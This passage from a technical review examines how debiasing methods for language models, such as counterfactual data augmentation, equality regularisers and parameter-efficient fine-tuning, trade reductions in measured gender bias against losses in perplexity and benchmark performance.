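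The perplexity results also depend on the model. CDA improved BERT's pseudo-perplexity from 4.47 to 4.10, and dropout improved it to 4.20. Meade and colleagues attribute these gains to the extra training on Wikipedia. GPT-2 had the same kind of extra training, but its predictions of Wikipedia text got worse, so something else must have harmed it, such as the settings for that training.

For BERT, the GLUE average changed by between −1.5 and +0.1 points. Meade and colleagues suggest two reasons, neither of which they tested, why GLUE scores stay fairly stable. The methods may not damage the model's vectors enough to matter, and fine-tuning on each task may help the model relearn what it lost. If relearning is the reason, the methods could have damaged the model even where its GLUE score stayed stable.

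### Fine-tuning and prompting at equal levels of bias

A fair comparison of methods has to hold the reduction in bias constant. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024) compared fine-tuning and prompting this way in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*. They used eight small LaMini models, with 61 to 256 million parameters, trained on the outputs of larger models to follow instructions.

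The researchers fine-tuned the models using either counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) or Kaneko and Bollegala's 2021 orthogonality penalty. The second method is an equality regulariser, so the experiment is partly a test of one. They also debiased the original models with prompts, using either a plain instruction to avoid stereotypes or a set of worked examples that contradict them.

For each comparison, Kaneko and colleagues chose fine-tuned models whose bias scores were within 0.005 of the prompted model's. They then tested the models on reading comprehension, inference between sentences, and working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Both fine-tuning methods reduced performance more than either prompt did.

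The researchers attribute the difference to changes in the models' parameters. To support this, they gave the original and debiased models the same inputs and compared their final vectors by cosine similarity, where 1 means no change in direction.

| Method | Reading comprehension | Inference | Reference resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Orthogonality penalty | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
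| Instruction in the prompt | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Fine-tuning clearly changed the vectors more, and the penalty changed them more than CDA did. But a large change need not be harmful, since any successful training on a new task also changes a model's vectors. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on the same text without debiasing, so there is no way to tell how much of the loss came from reducing bias and how much from further training of a small model. The result is good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce performance more than prompting does at the same level of bias, but weaker evidence about the cause.

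### Reports of no loss

Two papers from 2023 report that debiasing left performance intact or improved it. Neither tested an equality term, and the evidence in both is less favourable than their conclusions.

Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-tuning*, combined debiasing with training on a downstream task. Their method masks the gendered words in a training sentence and has a masked language model fill the gaps. "He is a powerful actor" might become "she is a powerful actress". A classifier must then give the altered sentence its original label. The joint loss is

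loss = α × word-prediction loss + (1 − α) × classification loss

Here α sets the balance between the two parts. The formula does not compare male with female words, and debiasing depends entirely on the substitutions.

Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on three GLUE tasks. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, their method raised scores by 0.02 to 1.19 points, and five of the six gains were 0.13 or less. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive film reviews from negative ones, BERT's gain of 0.13 points amounts to one more correct answer out of 872.

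The researchers also ran a control that masked 5% of the words at random, gendered or not. It scored higher than Gender-tuning in five of the six comparisons. Any real gain therefore probably came from training on varied sentences, which can help a classifier generalise, and not from treating men and women more equally. Gender-tuning did bring SEAT's average effect size closer to zero in all six cases, but SEAT is an unreliable test of bias. The researchers measured performance only on the task each model had just learned, so they could not tell whether other abilities suffered.

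Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2023), in *A Trip Towards Fairness*, fine-tuned larger models from the LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families. They used the ordinary language-modelling loss on sentences that people had rewritten to change the gender, ethnicity or age of the person described, such as "men like shopping" for "women like shopping". With LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model, they trained the equivalent of less than 0.5% of each model's parameters.

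The paper concludes that debiasing did not reduce the performance of LLaMA and OPT on GLUE, but its perplexity results on StereoSet's sentences suggest otherwise. The stereotype scores in the table cover all of StereoSet's categories, and the GLUE averages cover the eight tasks for which the paper lists scores.

| Model | Stereotype score before | After | Perplexity before | After | GLUE average before | After |
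|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 65.7 | 65.1 | 152.6 | 244.4 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 66.8 | 64.5 | 264.1 | 308.7 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
| BLOOM, 560 million | 58.7 | 58.9 | 684.5 | 574.3 | 60.1 | 57.3 |
| BLOOM, 3 billion | 61.4 | 62.0 | 397.9 | 338 | 64.4 | 61.4 |

LLaMA's perplexity rose by 60%, while its stereotype score fell by about half a point and its GLUE average went up. In the two smaller BLOOM models, perplexity improved, but GLUE scores fell by about three points and stereotype scores rose slightly. Whether debiasing reduced performance in this experiment therefore depends on the measure used.

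The GLUE results for OPT also call for some caution. Before debiasing, the smallest OPT model scored 50.2% on QNLI and 50.9% on SST-2, where guessing gives about 50%, so it had almost no performance to lose on either task.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Beyond Model Weights* (Saito, Oba and colleagues, 2026), the most recent test of an equality term, studies a different kind of language model. Diffusion language models start with a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, often several words at once. The paper tests LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, which have 8 billion parameters each, and Dream, which has 7 billion.

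Their questions came from Open-BBQ, an open-ended version of a standard bias test called BBQ. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. For ambiguous questions like this one, the bias score is

bias score = (stereotypical answers − anti-stereotypical answers) / all answers

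Zero means that the model names the two people equally often, or neither of them.

Saito and colleagues trained the models with LoRA, using two objectives. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to give the correct final answer. In self-distillation, it learned to predict masked words as its original version did after seeing more of the finished text. They then repeated the training with each of three equality terms:

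- the log ratio from Qian and colleagues, applied to the two people in the question
- the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a group of words' shares of the probability and an even split
- the variance of the words' log probabilities

All three applied only to ambiguous questions, like Arzaghi and colleagues' penalty.

Supervised fine-tuning without an equality term lowered LLaDA's bias score from 0.123 to 0.015, and adding the Jensen–Shannon term reduced it to zero. Most of the reduction came from training on correct answers. Gender contributed little to the initial bias, with a score of only 0.039 for gender identity. Supervised fine-tuning reduced that score to 0.004, and adding the log ratio changed it to −0.004. The larger biases concerned age, physical appearance, disability and social class.

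Saito and colleagues measured other abilities with GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following precise instructions) and MMLU (general knowledge). For each of the three models, at least one debiasing strategy caused no statistically significant loss on any of these tests. Supervised fine-tuning preserved GSM8K performance on all three.

Self-distillation did worse. Every version lowered the GSM8K scores of LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, as well as Dream's IFEval score. Some of these versions had no equality term, so the term cannot be the only cause. The researchers suggest that Dream lost some ability to follow instructions because the training forced it to put its answers in a fixed format.

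Performance depended heavily on the regulariser's weight, λ. In a pilot run with the variance term, λ = 1 worked well, but at λ = 3 the model's outputs shrank to less than a third of their former length and it stopped writing an answer in the required format. This happened even though LoRA left the original parameters frozen.

Saito and colleagues also cite two 2025 papers as evidence that debiasing can reduce accuracy, particularly when it involves fine-tuning a model's weights, but they do not give the size of the losses. One paper, by Yisong Xiao and colleagues, is about a method of neutralising stereotypical associations. The other, by Daiki Shirafuji and colleagues, surveys ways of merging models to reduce bias.

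The best recent evidence on whole-model fine-tuning with an equality term comes from Arzaghi and colleagues, who found almost no rise in perplexity. Their loss also penalised departures from the original model's predictions, which probably helped. Shrestha and Srinivasan trained BERT models towards an even split without this penalty and found a larger drop in performance.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Debias*, report a gain in performance from a method unrelated to the 2021 one of the same name. They trained Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model that reasons in writing before it answers, to notice and correct stereotypes in its own reasoning. For each training example, they compute a margin r, which measures how much more the trained model favours an unbiased continuation over a biased one than the original model did. The loss includes a "fairness regularizer" based on

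J = (Σ r)² / (B × Σ r²)

where B is the number of examples in a batch. Two examples with margins of 1 and 1 give J = 1, while margins of 2 and 0 give J = 0.5. Training pushes J towards 1, so that the model improves on hard examples as well as easy ones. Despite its name, this term evens out progress across examples and does not compare male with female words, so it is not an equality term.

Accuracy rose from 95.2% to 97.0% on BBQ, from 87.2% to 87.6% on GSM8K, and from 83.7% to 93.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Debiasing alone is unlikely to explain the nine-point gain on ARC-Challenge. Feng and colleagues first trained the model on 10,000 BBQ questions with explanations written by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, and it may have learned to reason better from those explanations. After this first stage, accuracy had already reached 92.9% on ARC-Challenge but had fallen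 to 86.2% on GSM8K.

When they also varied the strength of the additional training terms, the average over six bias tests and two ability tests peaked at 81.7 with moderate weights and fell to 80.6 with strong ones. This decline is much smaller than the collapse that Saito and colleagues saw at λ = 3.

### The results side by side

The first seven rows of the table cover equality terms, and the rest cover other methods. The bias measures differ from row to row, so the reductions are not directly comparable.

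| Method | Model | Parameters changed | Change in bias | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalising loss (Barikeri and colleagues) | DialoGPT | All | No significant gender bias before; tended towards the opposite stereotype after | Perplexity rose sharply; state tracking 0.944 to 0.941 |
| Attribute distance loss (Barikeri and colleagues) | DialoGPT | All | As above | State tracking 0.944 to 0.688 |
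| Squared difference in scores (Sundararaman and Subramanian) | BERT with an added layer | Added layer only | Gap between male and female versions 11.1 to 5.7 points | Accuracy 69.4% to 67.6% on other categories, 91.5% to 76.1% on the training category |
| Log ratio (Liu and colleagues) | GPT-2 Large and XL | All | Stereotype scores 52.1 and 55.1, both to 44.4 | Perplexity up 4.2% and 4.5% |
| Divergence from an even split (Shrestha and Srinivasan) | BERT and DistilBERT | All | Over 98% of measured bias removed | Loss on ordinary text up 2.3% to 14.5% |
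| Gap penalty with three other terms (Arzaghi and colleagues) | Llama-3.1, 8 billion | All | Probability gap 0.560 to 0.059 | Perplexity 9.452 to 9.459 |
| Supervised fine-tuning with log ratio (Saito and colleagues) | LLaDA, 8 billion | Added LoRA matrices | Gender score 0.039 to −0.004 | No significant loss on GSM8K, IFEval or MMLU |
| CDA (Meade and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | All | Stereotype score 62.7 to 64.0 | Perplexity 30.2 to 35.3; GLUE 73.0 to 74.2 |
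| SentenceDebias (Meade and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small | None (projection) | Stereotype score 62.7 to 56.1 | Perplexity 30.2 to 65.5; GLUE 73.0 to 72.6 |
| Gender-tuning (Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues) | BERT, on SST-2 | All | Average SEAT effect size 0.29 to 0.18 | Accuracy 92.0% to 92.1% |
| Rewritten text (Ranaldi and colleagues) | LLaMA, 7 billion | LoRA, under 0.5% | Stereotype score, all categories, 65.7 to 65.1 | Perplexity 152.6 to 244.4; GLUE 64.2 to 64.8 |
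| Self-Debias, 2026 (Feng and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned weights | BBQ accuracy 95.2% to 97.0% | GSM8K 87.2% to 87.6% |

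## Do the usual benchmarks show the loss?

The usual benchmarks often miss the loss. GLUE averages barely changed in most of Meade and colleagues' tests, but few GLUE questions depend on gender, so a model could become much worse at handling gender without much change in its average. Tests that target gender do find losses, some of them large. It is harder to tell how much of each loss is useful knowledge and how much is the stereotype that debiasing was meant to remove.

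### How an average can hide damage

SST-2, the GLUE task on film reviews, has 872 sentences in its development set, and 187 of them contain a female word. If debiasing cut accuracy on those 187 by ten points and didn't affect the rest, the SST-2 score would fall by 2.1 points and the average over nine GLUE tasks by 0.24. Counting female words also overstates how much GLUE tests gender, because a model can tell that "she gives a brilliant performance" is praise without knowing anything about women.

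Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, counted the development items that contain female, male and occupational words. The table gives these counts as shares of each task's items.

| Task | All items | With female words | With male words | With occupational words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 1,043 | 17% | 69% | 9% |
| MNLI | 9,832 | 35% | 90% | 14% |
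| MRPC | 408 | 25% | 96% | 24% |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 39% | 98% | 20% |
| QQP | 40,430 | 18% | 73% | 8% |
| RTE | 277 | 41% | 97% | 34% |
| SST-2 | 872 | 21% | 79% | 9% |
| STS-B | 1,500 | 34% | 85% | 10% |
| WNLI | 71 | 38% | 100% | 8% |

The male counts look implausibly high, with 98% of QNLI items counted as mentioning a man. The search may have matched letters inside longer words, such as "he" in "the". If so, it probably inflated the female counts too, since "her" is in "there". Either way, the items counted as male make up nearly the whole test on most tasks, so their results add little to the full test results.

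### Context debiasing

Kaneko and colleagues compared CDA, dropout and context debiasing. Only context debiasing resembles an equality term. It is the orthogonality penalty that Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, designed for models such as BERT. Its main term is

gender penalty = Σ ( v(a) · E(t) )²

where v(a) is the average vector for a gendered word a, and E(t) is the vector for a neutral word t in a particular sentence. A second term keeps the model close to its original state:

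retention penalty = Σ ‖E(w) − E_original(w)‖²

This sum covers every word w in the sentences that contain a gendered word, so it protects the model's handling of "she" and "he" but not of sentences about nurses. The total loss is 0.2 times the gender penalty plus 0.8 times the retention penalty.

Kaneko and Bollegala tested five models on five of the smaller GLUE tasks. As a control, they also drew the words for both roles at random from the combined lists of gendered and neutral words, so the regulariser no longer specifically separated occupations from gender. The table gives average scores for the version that acts on every layer.

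| Model | Untreated | Context debiasing | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 75.8 | 74.9 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa | 80.6 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| ALBERT | 79.2 | 67.5 | 66.7 |
| DistilBERT | 70.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| ELECTRA | 72.0 | 73.6 | 72.6 |

The usual benchmarks can reveal a loss if it is big enough. RoBERTa and ALBERT each lost about 12 points. The random control lowered scores at least as much, which suggests that the extra training caused the loss, not the attempt to make occupations neutral. Kaneko and Bollegala suspect that these two models are more sensitive to fine-tuning.

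### GLUE scores split by gender words

The 2023 experiment used only BERT, which context debiasing had harmed only slightly. Kaneko and colleagues fine-tuned it on each full GLUE training set, with and without debiasing. They then compared scores on the whole development set with scores on the items that contain each type of word. The table shows the change in points from BERT without debiasing.

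| Task | CDA, all | CDA, female | Dropout, all | Dropout, female | Context, all | Context, female | Context, occupational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | −1.36 | −3.42 | +0.42 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.86 | −0.55 |
| MNLI | −0.55 | −0.90 | +0.23 | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.47 | −0.32 |
| MRPC | −0.96 | −1.28 | −0.82 | −1.12 | −0.88 | −1.01 | −0.92 |
| QNLI | −1.13 | −1.42 | −1.01 | −1.11 | +0.25 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
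| QQP | −0.21 | −0.69 | +0.53 | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| RTE | −1.16 | −1.21 | −1.01 | −1.24 | −0.43 | −0.65 | −0.73 |
| SST-2 | −0.11 | −0.81 | +0.45 | +0.20 | +0.22 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| STS-B | −1.01 | −1.95 | +0.21 | +0.09 | −0.08 | −0.31 | −0.34 |
| WNLI | −2.82 | −3.07 | −2.01 | −2.21 | −1.52 | −1.88 | −1.61 |

In all 27 comparisons, the change in performance was worse on items with female words than on the task as a whole, and the same was true of items with occupational words in 25 of the 27. On SST-2, context debiasing appears to improve performance overall but reduce it slightly on items with female words. These differences also roughly match what each method changes. For example, CDA swaps gendered words but not occupational ones, and on CoLA its effect on occupational items (−1.45) was close to its overall effect.

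But most of the differences are tiny. SST-2 has 187 female items, so one answer changes the score by 0.53 points, and a fall of 0.15 is about a quarter of an answer. If debiasing changed 5% of the answers at random, with gains as likely as losses, the net change on those items would have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is larger than the effect of either CDA or context debiasing on them. On MNLI's 3,467 female items, the standard deviation would be 0.4 points, so CDA's fall of 0.90 is more convincing than context debiasing's fall of 0.47.

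The reported falls in WNLI accuracy, between 1.6 and 2.7 points, are also puzzling because only six items contain an occupational word, so one changed answer moves accuracy on them by 16.7 points. Only an average over dozens of runs could produce a fall of 2.71, but the paper mentions neither repeated runs nor error bars.

In a second experiment, Kaneko and colleagues varied the strength of debiasing by swapping the gendered pronouns in a share r of a task's sentences. They raised r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and fine-tuned BERT each time. On the three largest tasks (QQP, MNLI and QNLI), the performance loss on items with female, male or occupational words grew as r increased. Across all items in QQP and MNLI, it rose and fell with no clear trend. In a separate test, bias decreased as r increased, so more debiasing went with more damage on items with these words. But swapping pronouns also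 turns "she gets pregnant" into "he gets pregnant", so part of the damage probably came from training on false sentences.

Researchers still mostly check for side effects with general tests. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (Pan, Raj and colleagues, 2026) used commonsense and school science questions and found that several fine-tuning and editing methods substantially reduced accuracy. Such tests detect broad damage, but their questions weren't chosen to show whether a model still uses gender correctly.

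### Does the model still know when gender matters?

*Dual Debiasing* (2025) distinguishes stereotypical gender cues from factual ones. A debiased model still needs the factual cues. For example, a chatbot that has learned a user's pronouns should keep using them. Pronoun resolution tests some of a model's ability to use factual cues, and *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021) includes it among its measures.

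A more direct test comes from Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*. They collected 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit and masked one gendered word in each. In 984 of them the context settles the gender, as "actress" does in "The actress said that ___ was tired". In the other 1,522 it does not. For each sentence they take the gap between the probabilities of the likeliest male word and the likeliest female word. The gender-specific score is the average gap where the context settles the gender, and the gender-neutral score is one minus the average gap where it does not. Both are ideally 100%, and the combined score is their harmonic mean. The results for the base version of BERT were:

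| Treatment | Gender-specific score | Gender-neutral score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 | 63.9 | 60.8 |
| Context debiasing | 59.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 |
| Dropout | 55.2 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| CDA | 34.1 | 86.4 | 48.9 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.9 | 91.8 | 24.2 |

Auto-Debias (2022) is the most relevant method here because it uses an equality term. It searches for prompts on which the model's predictions differ most between men and women, then fine-tunes the model to make those predictions equal. It removed most of BERT's preference for one gender in neutral sentences, but also three quarters of its useful preference in sentences where the gender was clear. Context debiasing preserved the useful preference but left the model slightly more biased by this measure.

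The loss barely shows in GLUE scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models* that Auto-Debias lowered BERT's GLUE average from 79.2 to 77.4. Nearly all of that drop came from WNLI's 71 questions, and the average over the other eight tasks fell by 0.1 points.

DiFair is flawed too, because its gender-specific score uses the size of the gap but not its direction, so a model that confidently chose the wrong gender would score well. The score also falls if a model becomes less likely to predict gendered words at all. Zakizadeh and colleagues checked for this and found that BERT's top prediction was a gendered word in 80% of the gender-specific sentences before Auto-Debias and 63% after. Some of the loss may therefore come from BERT becoming worse at filling blanks in general, though they attribute most of it to lower confidence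 about gender.

Chen and colleagues tested whether debiased models keep facts about social groups, such as that mothers give birth. They generated the facts with GPT-4, checked them by hand, and measured how often a debiased model gave the same answer as the original. BERT kept 75% of its answers about gender after CDA and 58% after Auto-Debias, but its StereoSet language modelling score hardly changed with CDA (84.2 to 83.1) and improved with Auto-Debias (to 86.3). Most of the retention scores are multiples of 1/48, so the gender set seems to contain at most a few dozen facts. The retention score also counts a corrected mistake as a loss.

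Their own method adds a small network to BERT and trains it with an equality term and two terms that penalise changes to the model's other predictions. With all three terms, BERT kept 96% of the gender facts and had a language modelling score of 86.3. Without one of the two penalties, it kept 44% and scored 58.5. The stereotype scores were almost the same, at 51.2 and 50.0, so measured bias does not explain the difference in damage.

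### Questions where treating groups alike is wrong

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness benchmarks and found that 32 reward a model for ignoring differences between groups. They built eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models recognise differences that matter. Half the questions in each set call for distinguishing between two groups, and half for treating them the same.

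Four of the eight question sets are factual and cover religion by country, the demographic make-up of occupations, American discrimination law and grounds for asylum. One question is whether a synagogue could restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews or to Presbyterians, and the right answer is Reform Jews. The other four sets contain questions that depend on values, such as which of two assumptions about people is more harmful, or who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party.

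The benchmark has two scores. DiffAware is the share of correct answers on the questions where the groups differ. CtxtAware is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of equal-treatment questions on which the model wrongly singles out a group. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 difference questions right and wrongly singles out a group on 200 equal-treatment questions, its DiffAware is 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 600/800, or 0.75. A model that always answers "both the same" has a DiffAware of zero.

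In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemma-2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two older fairness benchmarks but rarely reached 0.75 on the new ones. The researchers also gave three of the larger models four debiasing prompts, such as an instruction to avoid stereotypes. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, and fell more on the questions about values. Some models that had correctly identified an occupation in which women were overrepresented now answered that neither gender was. The exception to the fall was the asylum questions, where the prompts may have made models more likely to grant one group's claim than to refuse both.

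These prompts changed no parameters, so forgetting cannot explain the lower scores. The instruction to treat groups alike was enough to lower them. An equality term that ignores context trains a model to do much the same thing, but Wang and colleagues did not test one. They also did not report results for gender separately from race and religion, and they left out medical reasons for treating groups differently.

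A low score may also reflect a tendency to answer "the same" rather than a lack of knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four sets about values. They asked each model whether the situation called for equal or different treatment before asking for its answer. This method gave the highest DiffAware score in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. Yet Llama-3.1 labelled 81% to 100% of the questions in each set as calling for different treatment, when the correct figure was 50%. DiffAware does not penalise false distinctions, so some of the improvement may come from models singling out a group more often.

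Fine-tuning can also teach the distinction. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to judge whether a question requires recognising group differences, and accuracy rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. All of the gain came from equal-treatment questions, where it rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%. But after the first stage of training, the model's explanations had become more harmful even as its judgements improved, and a test that scored only the yes-or-no judgement would have missed this. In one case, the model correctly judged that a Catholic diocese could prefer Catholic candidates, but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Further training on safer explanations removed 72.6% of such cases.

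### Lost knowledge or a lost stereotype?

A stereotype can help a model get the right answer. Suppose a pronoun test has 100 sentences, and the stereotype points to the right person in 80 of them. A model that always follows the stereotype scores 80%. If debiasing removes the stereotype and the model has to guess, it scores 50%. That 30-point fall could be mistaken for serious damage, though the model has lost only what debiasing was meant to remove. If the stereotype were right in only 50 of the sentences, both models would score 50%.

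This could explain part of the loss on GLUE items with female or occupational words, because Kaneko and colleagues did not separate the items where a stereotype helps from the rest. It is a weaker objection to DiFair's gender-specific sentences. Their context determines the gender, so a model that no longer connects "actress" with "she" has lost useful information.

The right answers to some of Wang and colleagues' questions depend on one's values. One set is based on the assumption that employers should make special efforts to recruit underrepresented groups into well-paid jobs. Someone who rejects that assumption would regard a move towards "no effort is needed" as an improvement. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that match their purposes rather than average all eight. The factual sets are harder to dispute, but knowing that most nurses are women is close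 to the association that an equality term is supposed to weaken.

### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare methods at the same reduction in bias. It should also include a model fine-tuned on the same text for the same number of steps with λ = 0. Kaneko and Bollegala's random control shows that further training can lower scores by 12 points without any useful debiasing, and this baseline would help separate that loss from the regulariser's effect.

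Chen and colleagues found that counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) cut BERT's GLUE average from 79.2 to 62.8, whereas Meade and colleagues found that no debiasing method changed it by more than 1.5 points. In Chen and colleagues' results, CDA and dropout have identical scores on four tasks, including 2.07 on CoLA, where guessing scores 0. Fine-tuning on those tasks seems to have failed, leaving classifiers that gave almost the same answer every time, so these scores are weak evidence of what debiasing did to the model. A reliable comparison would need several random seeds, with failed runs reported as such.

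The questions should include many in which the text makes the gender clear, with the stereotype giving the right answer in half of them and the wrong answer in the rest. They should also include questions unrelated to gender, to detect broader damage. If debiasing changes 5% of answers, reducing the standard deviation of the net change to a quarter of a percentage point takes about 8,000 questions. Most GLUE evaluation sets are smaller than that, even before selecting the relevant questions.

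Researchers should test the model before and after fine-tuning it on a task, because this training may restore lost abilities and may also bring back the stereotype. DiFair tests models before task training and GLUE tests them after it, so their results can differ and both be correct. The score before task training matters more for people who only use a model through prompts.

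## Does freezing most of the model avoid the loss?

Freezing most of a model usually reduces the performance lost to debiasing, but does not reliably prevent it. In the clearest comparison, freezing roughly halved the loss. In other experiments, changing a tiny part of a model did severe damage. In one experiment, most of the advantage of freezing disappeared when the training text resembled the model's pre-training data.

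### Training only the embeddings of professions

In *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), Fatemi, Xing and colleagues trained RoBERTa further in two ways on the same text. The text consisted of Wikipedia sentences that mention professions, plus a copy of each with the gendered words swapped. It came to 6.1 gigabytes, compared with the 160 gigabytes used to pre-train RoBERTa.

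One version trained every parameter. The other, called GEEP (Gender Equality Prompt), froze the whole model and trained only new embeddings for 303 professions, starting from random values. These replaced the model's old embeddings for words such as "nurse" and add only about 0.2% to its size.

Both versions used RoBERTa's ordinary word-prediction loss with no equality term, so the experiment tests the effect of updating all the parameters, not of adding that term.

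| Test | Untreated | All parameters trained | Only new embeddings trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average (eight tasks) | 86.5 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| CoLA | 64.1 | 38.9 | 50.5 |
| RTE | 78.4 | 60.2 | 68.7 |
| Average of the other six tasks | 91.6 | 90.5 | 91.2 |
| Winogender accuracy | 50.9 | 57.3 | 64.5 |

The GLUE scores are averages of five runs and leave out WNLI, so they are more reliable than most in this field. CoLA and RTE account for 87% of the fully trained model's drop in score. Both have small training sets, and Fatemi and colleagues explain that such tasks depend more on what a model learned in pre-training.

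The frozen model did better than the other version on both Winogender and GLUE. After 20,000 of the 100,000 training steps, it scored 64.3 on Winogender and 85.9 on GLUE. The remaining steps raised its Winogender score by 0.2 points and lowered its GLUE score by 2.6, so stopping early would have avoided most of the loss.

Winogender accuracy is an imperfect measure of bias here. The untreated model was close to guessing between two candidates, so part of the improvement may come from greater skill at resolving pronouns. BERT's average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" for the 303 professions also fell, from 0.44 to 0.16 with all parameters trained and to 0.13 with only the new embeddings trained.

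With these similar reductions in bias, BERT's GLUE average fell from 82.0 to 81.3 without freezing and to 81.6 with it, a difference of only 0.3 points. Fine-tuning put much less of BERT's performance at risk in this experiment because it lasted only 10,000 steps and much of BERT's original training text also came from Wikipedia.

### Narrow text or swapped genders?

Fatemi and colleagues repeated the RoBERTa training on the same Wikipedia sentences without swapping any gendered words. The table gives GLUE averages.

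| Further training text | All parameters trained | Only new embeddings trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Original sentences | 81.4 | 85.1 |
| Original and gender-swapped sentences | 80.2 | 83.3 |

When all the parameters could change, training on the original sentences lowered performance by 5.1 points, and the swaps lowered it by another 1.2. Most of the loss therefore came from further training on narrow text and would have occurred without any debiasing.

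When only the new embeddings were trainable, the original sentences lowered performance by 1.4 points and the swaps lowered it by 1.8. Freezing greatly reduced the loss from the narrow text but not the loss from the swaps. This fits the earlier argument that freezing helps when the fine-tuning text is a poor sample of what the model has to do.

Another control added the new embeddings but trained every parameter. It scored 80.4 on GLUE and 58.6 on Winogender, close to the scores from ordinary whole-model training. GEEP's advantage therefore came from freezing the rest of the model.

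The frozen model's fall of 13.6 points on CoLA is hard to explain. Before fine-tuning on CoLA, its transformer layers and its embeddings of non-occupational words were unchanged. Kaneko and colleagues found occupational words in only 96 of CoLA's 1,043 development sentences. Guessing at random on all 96 would have lowered the model's score by only about 6 points.

The two groups may have used different lists of occupations, or the new embeddings may have disrupted fine-tuning on CoLA. Either way, the loss did not begin with forgetting in the transformer layers. DAMP left GLUE averages almost unchanged, but it keeps each occupation's embedding close to the old one, while GEEP initialises these embeddings randomly.

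### Adapters, prefixes and prompts

Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, compared whole-model fine-tuning with three methods that leave the original parameters frozen:

- Adapter tuning inserts a small network into each transformer layer.
- Prefix tuning adds trainable vectors to the attention calculation in each layer, as if extra words came before the text.
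- Prompt tuning adds such vectors only at the input.

An adapter changes a layer's vector h as follows:

h ← h + f(h W_down) W_up

In this experiment, W_down reduces the vector from 768 numbers to 16, f is a simple non-linear function, and W_up expands the result back to 768. Training changes only the adapter, which can therefore make only a limited range of corrections.

The researchers trained the smallest GPT-2 and the base version of BERT on gender-swapped Wikipedia text, again without an equality term. The table gives averages over five runs. The stereotype scores come from StereoSet's gender items, where 50 is ideal.

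| What they trained | Trainable parameters | GPT-2 stereotype score | GPT-2 perplexity | BERT stereotype score | BERT pseudo-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 62.7 | 29.7 | 60.3 | 5.17 |
| Whole model | 124 million (GPT-2), 110 million (BERT) | 61.9 | 81.8 | 56.4 | 5.52 |
| Adapters | 304,320 | 60.3 | 35.3 | 56.0 | 4.93 |
| Prefixes | 294,912 | 61.4 | 31.4 | 57.8 | 4.43 |
| Prompts | 12,288 | 61.3 | 30.6 | 58.1 | 4.64 |

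In GPT-2, all three restricted methods removed at least as much measured bias as whole-model fine-tuning, but they raised perplexity by only 3% to 19%, compared with 176%. In BERT, adapters and whole-model fine-tuning reached almost the same stereotype score, but pseudo-perplexity improved with adapters and worsened by 7% with whole-model fine-tuning.

The size of GPT-2's loss depended heavily on the training text. In single runs, Xie and Lukasiewicz also tried longer passages and a different source.

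| Gender-swapped text | Perplexity, whole model | Perplexity, adapters | Stereotype score, whole model | Stereotype score, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single Wikipedia sentences | 80.5 | 34.9 | 61.3 | 60.5 |
| Wikipedia passages of 1,024 tokens | 56.5 | 34.5 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| OpenWebText passages of 1,024 tokens | 38.3 | 33.1 | 62.4 | 61.9 |

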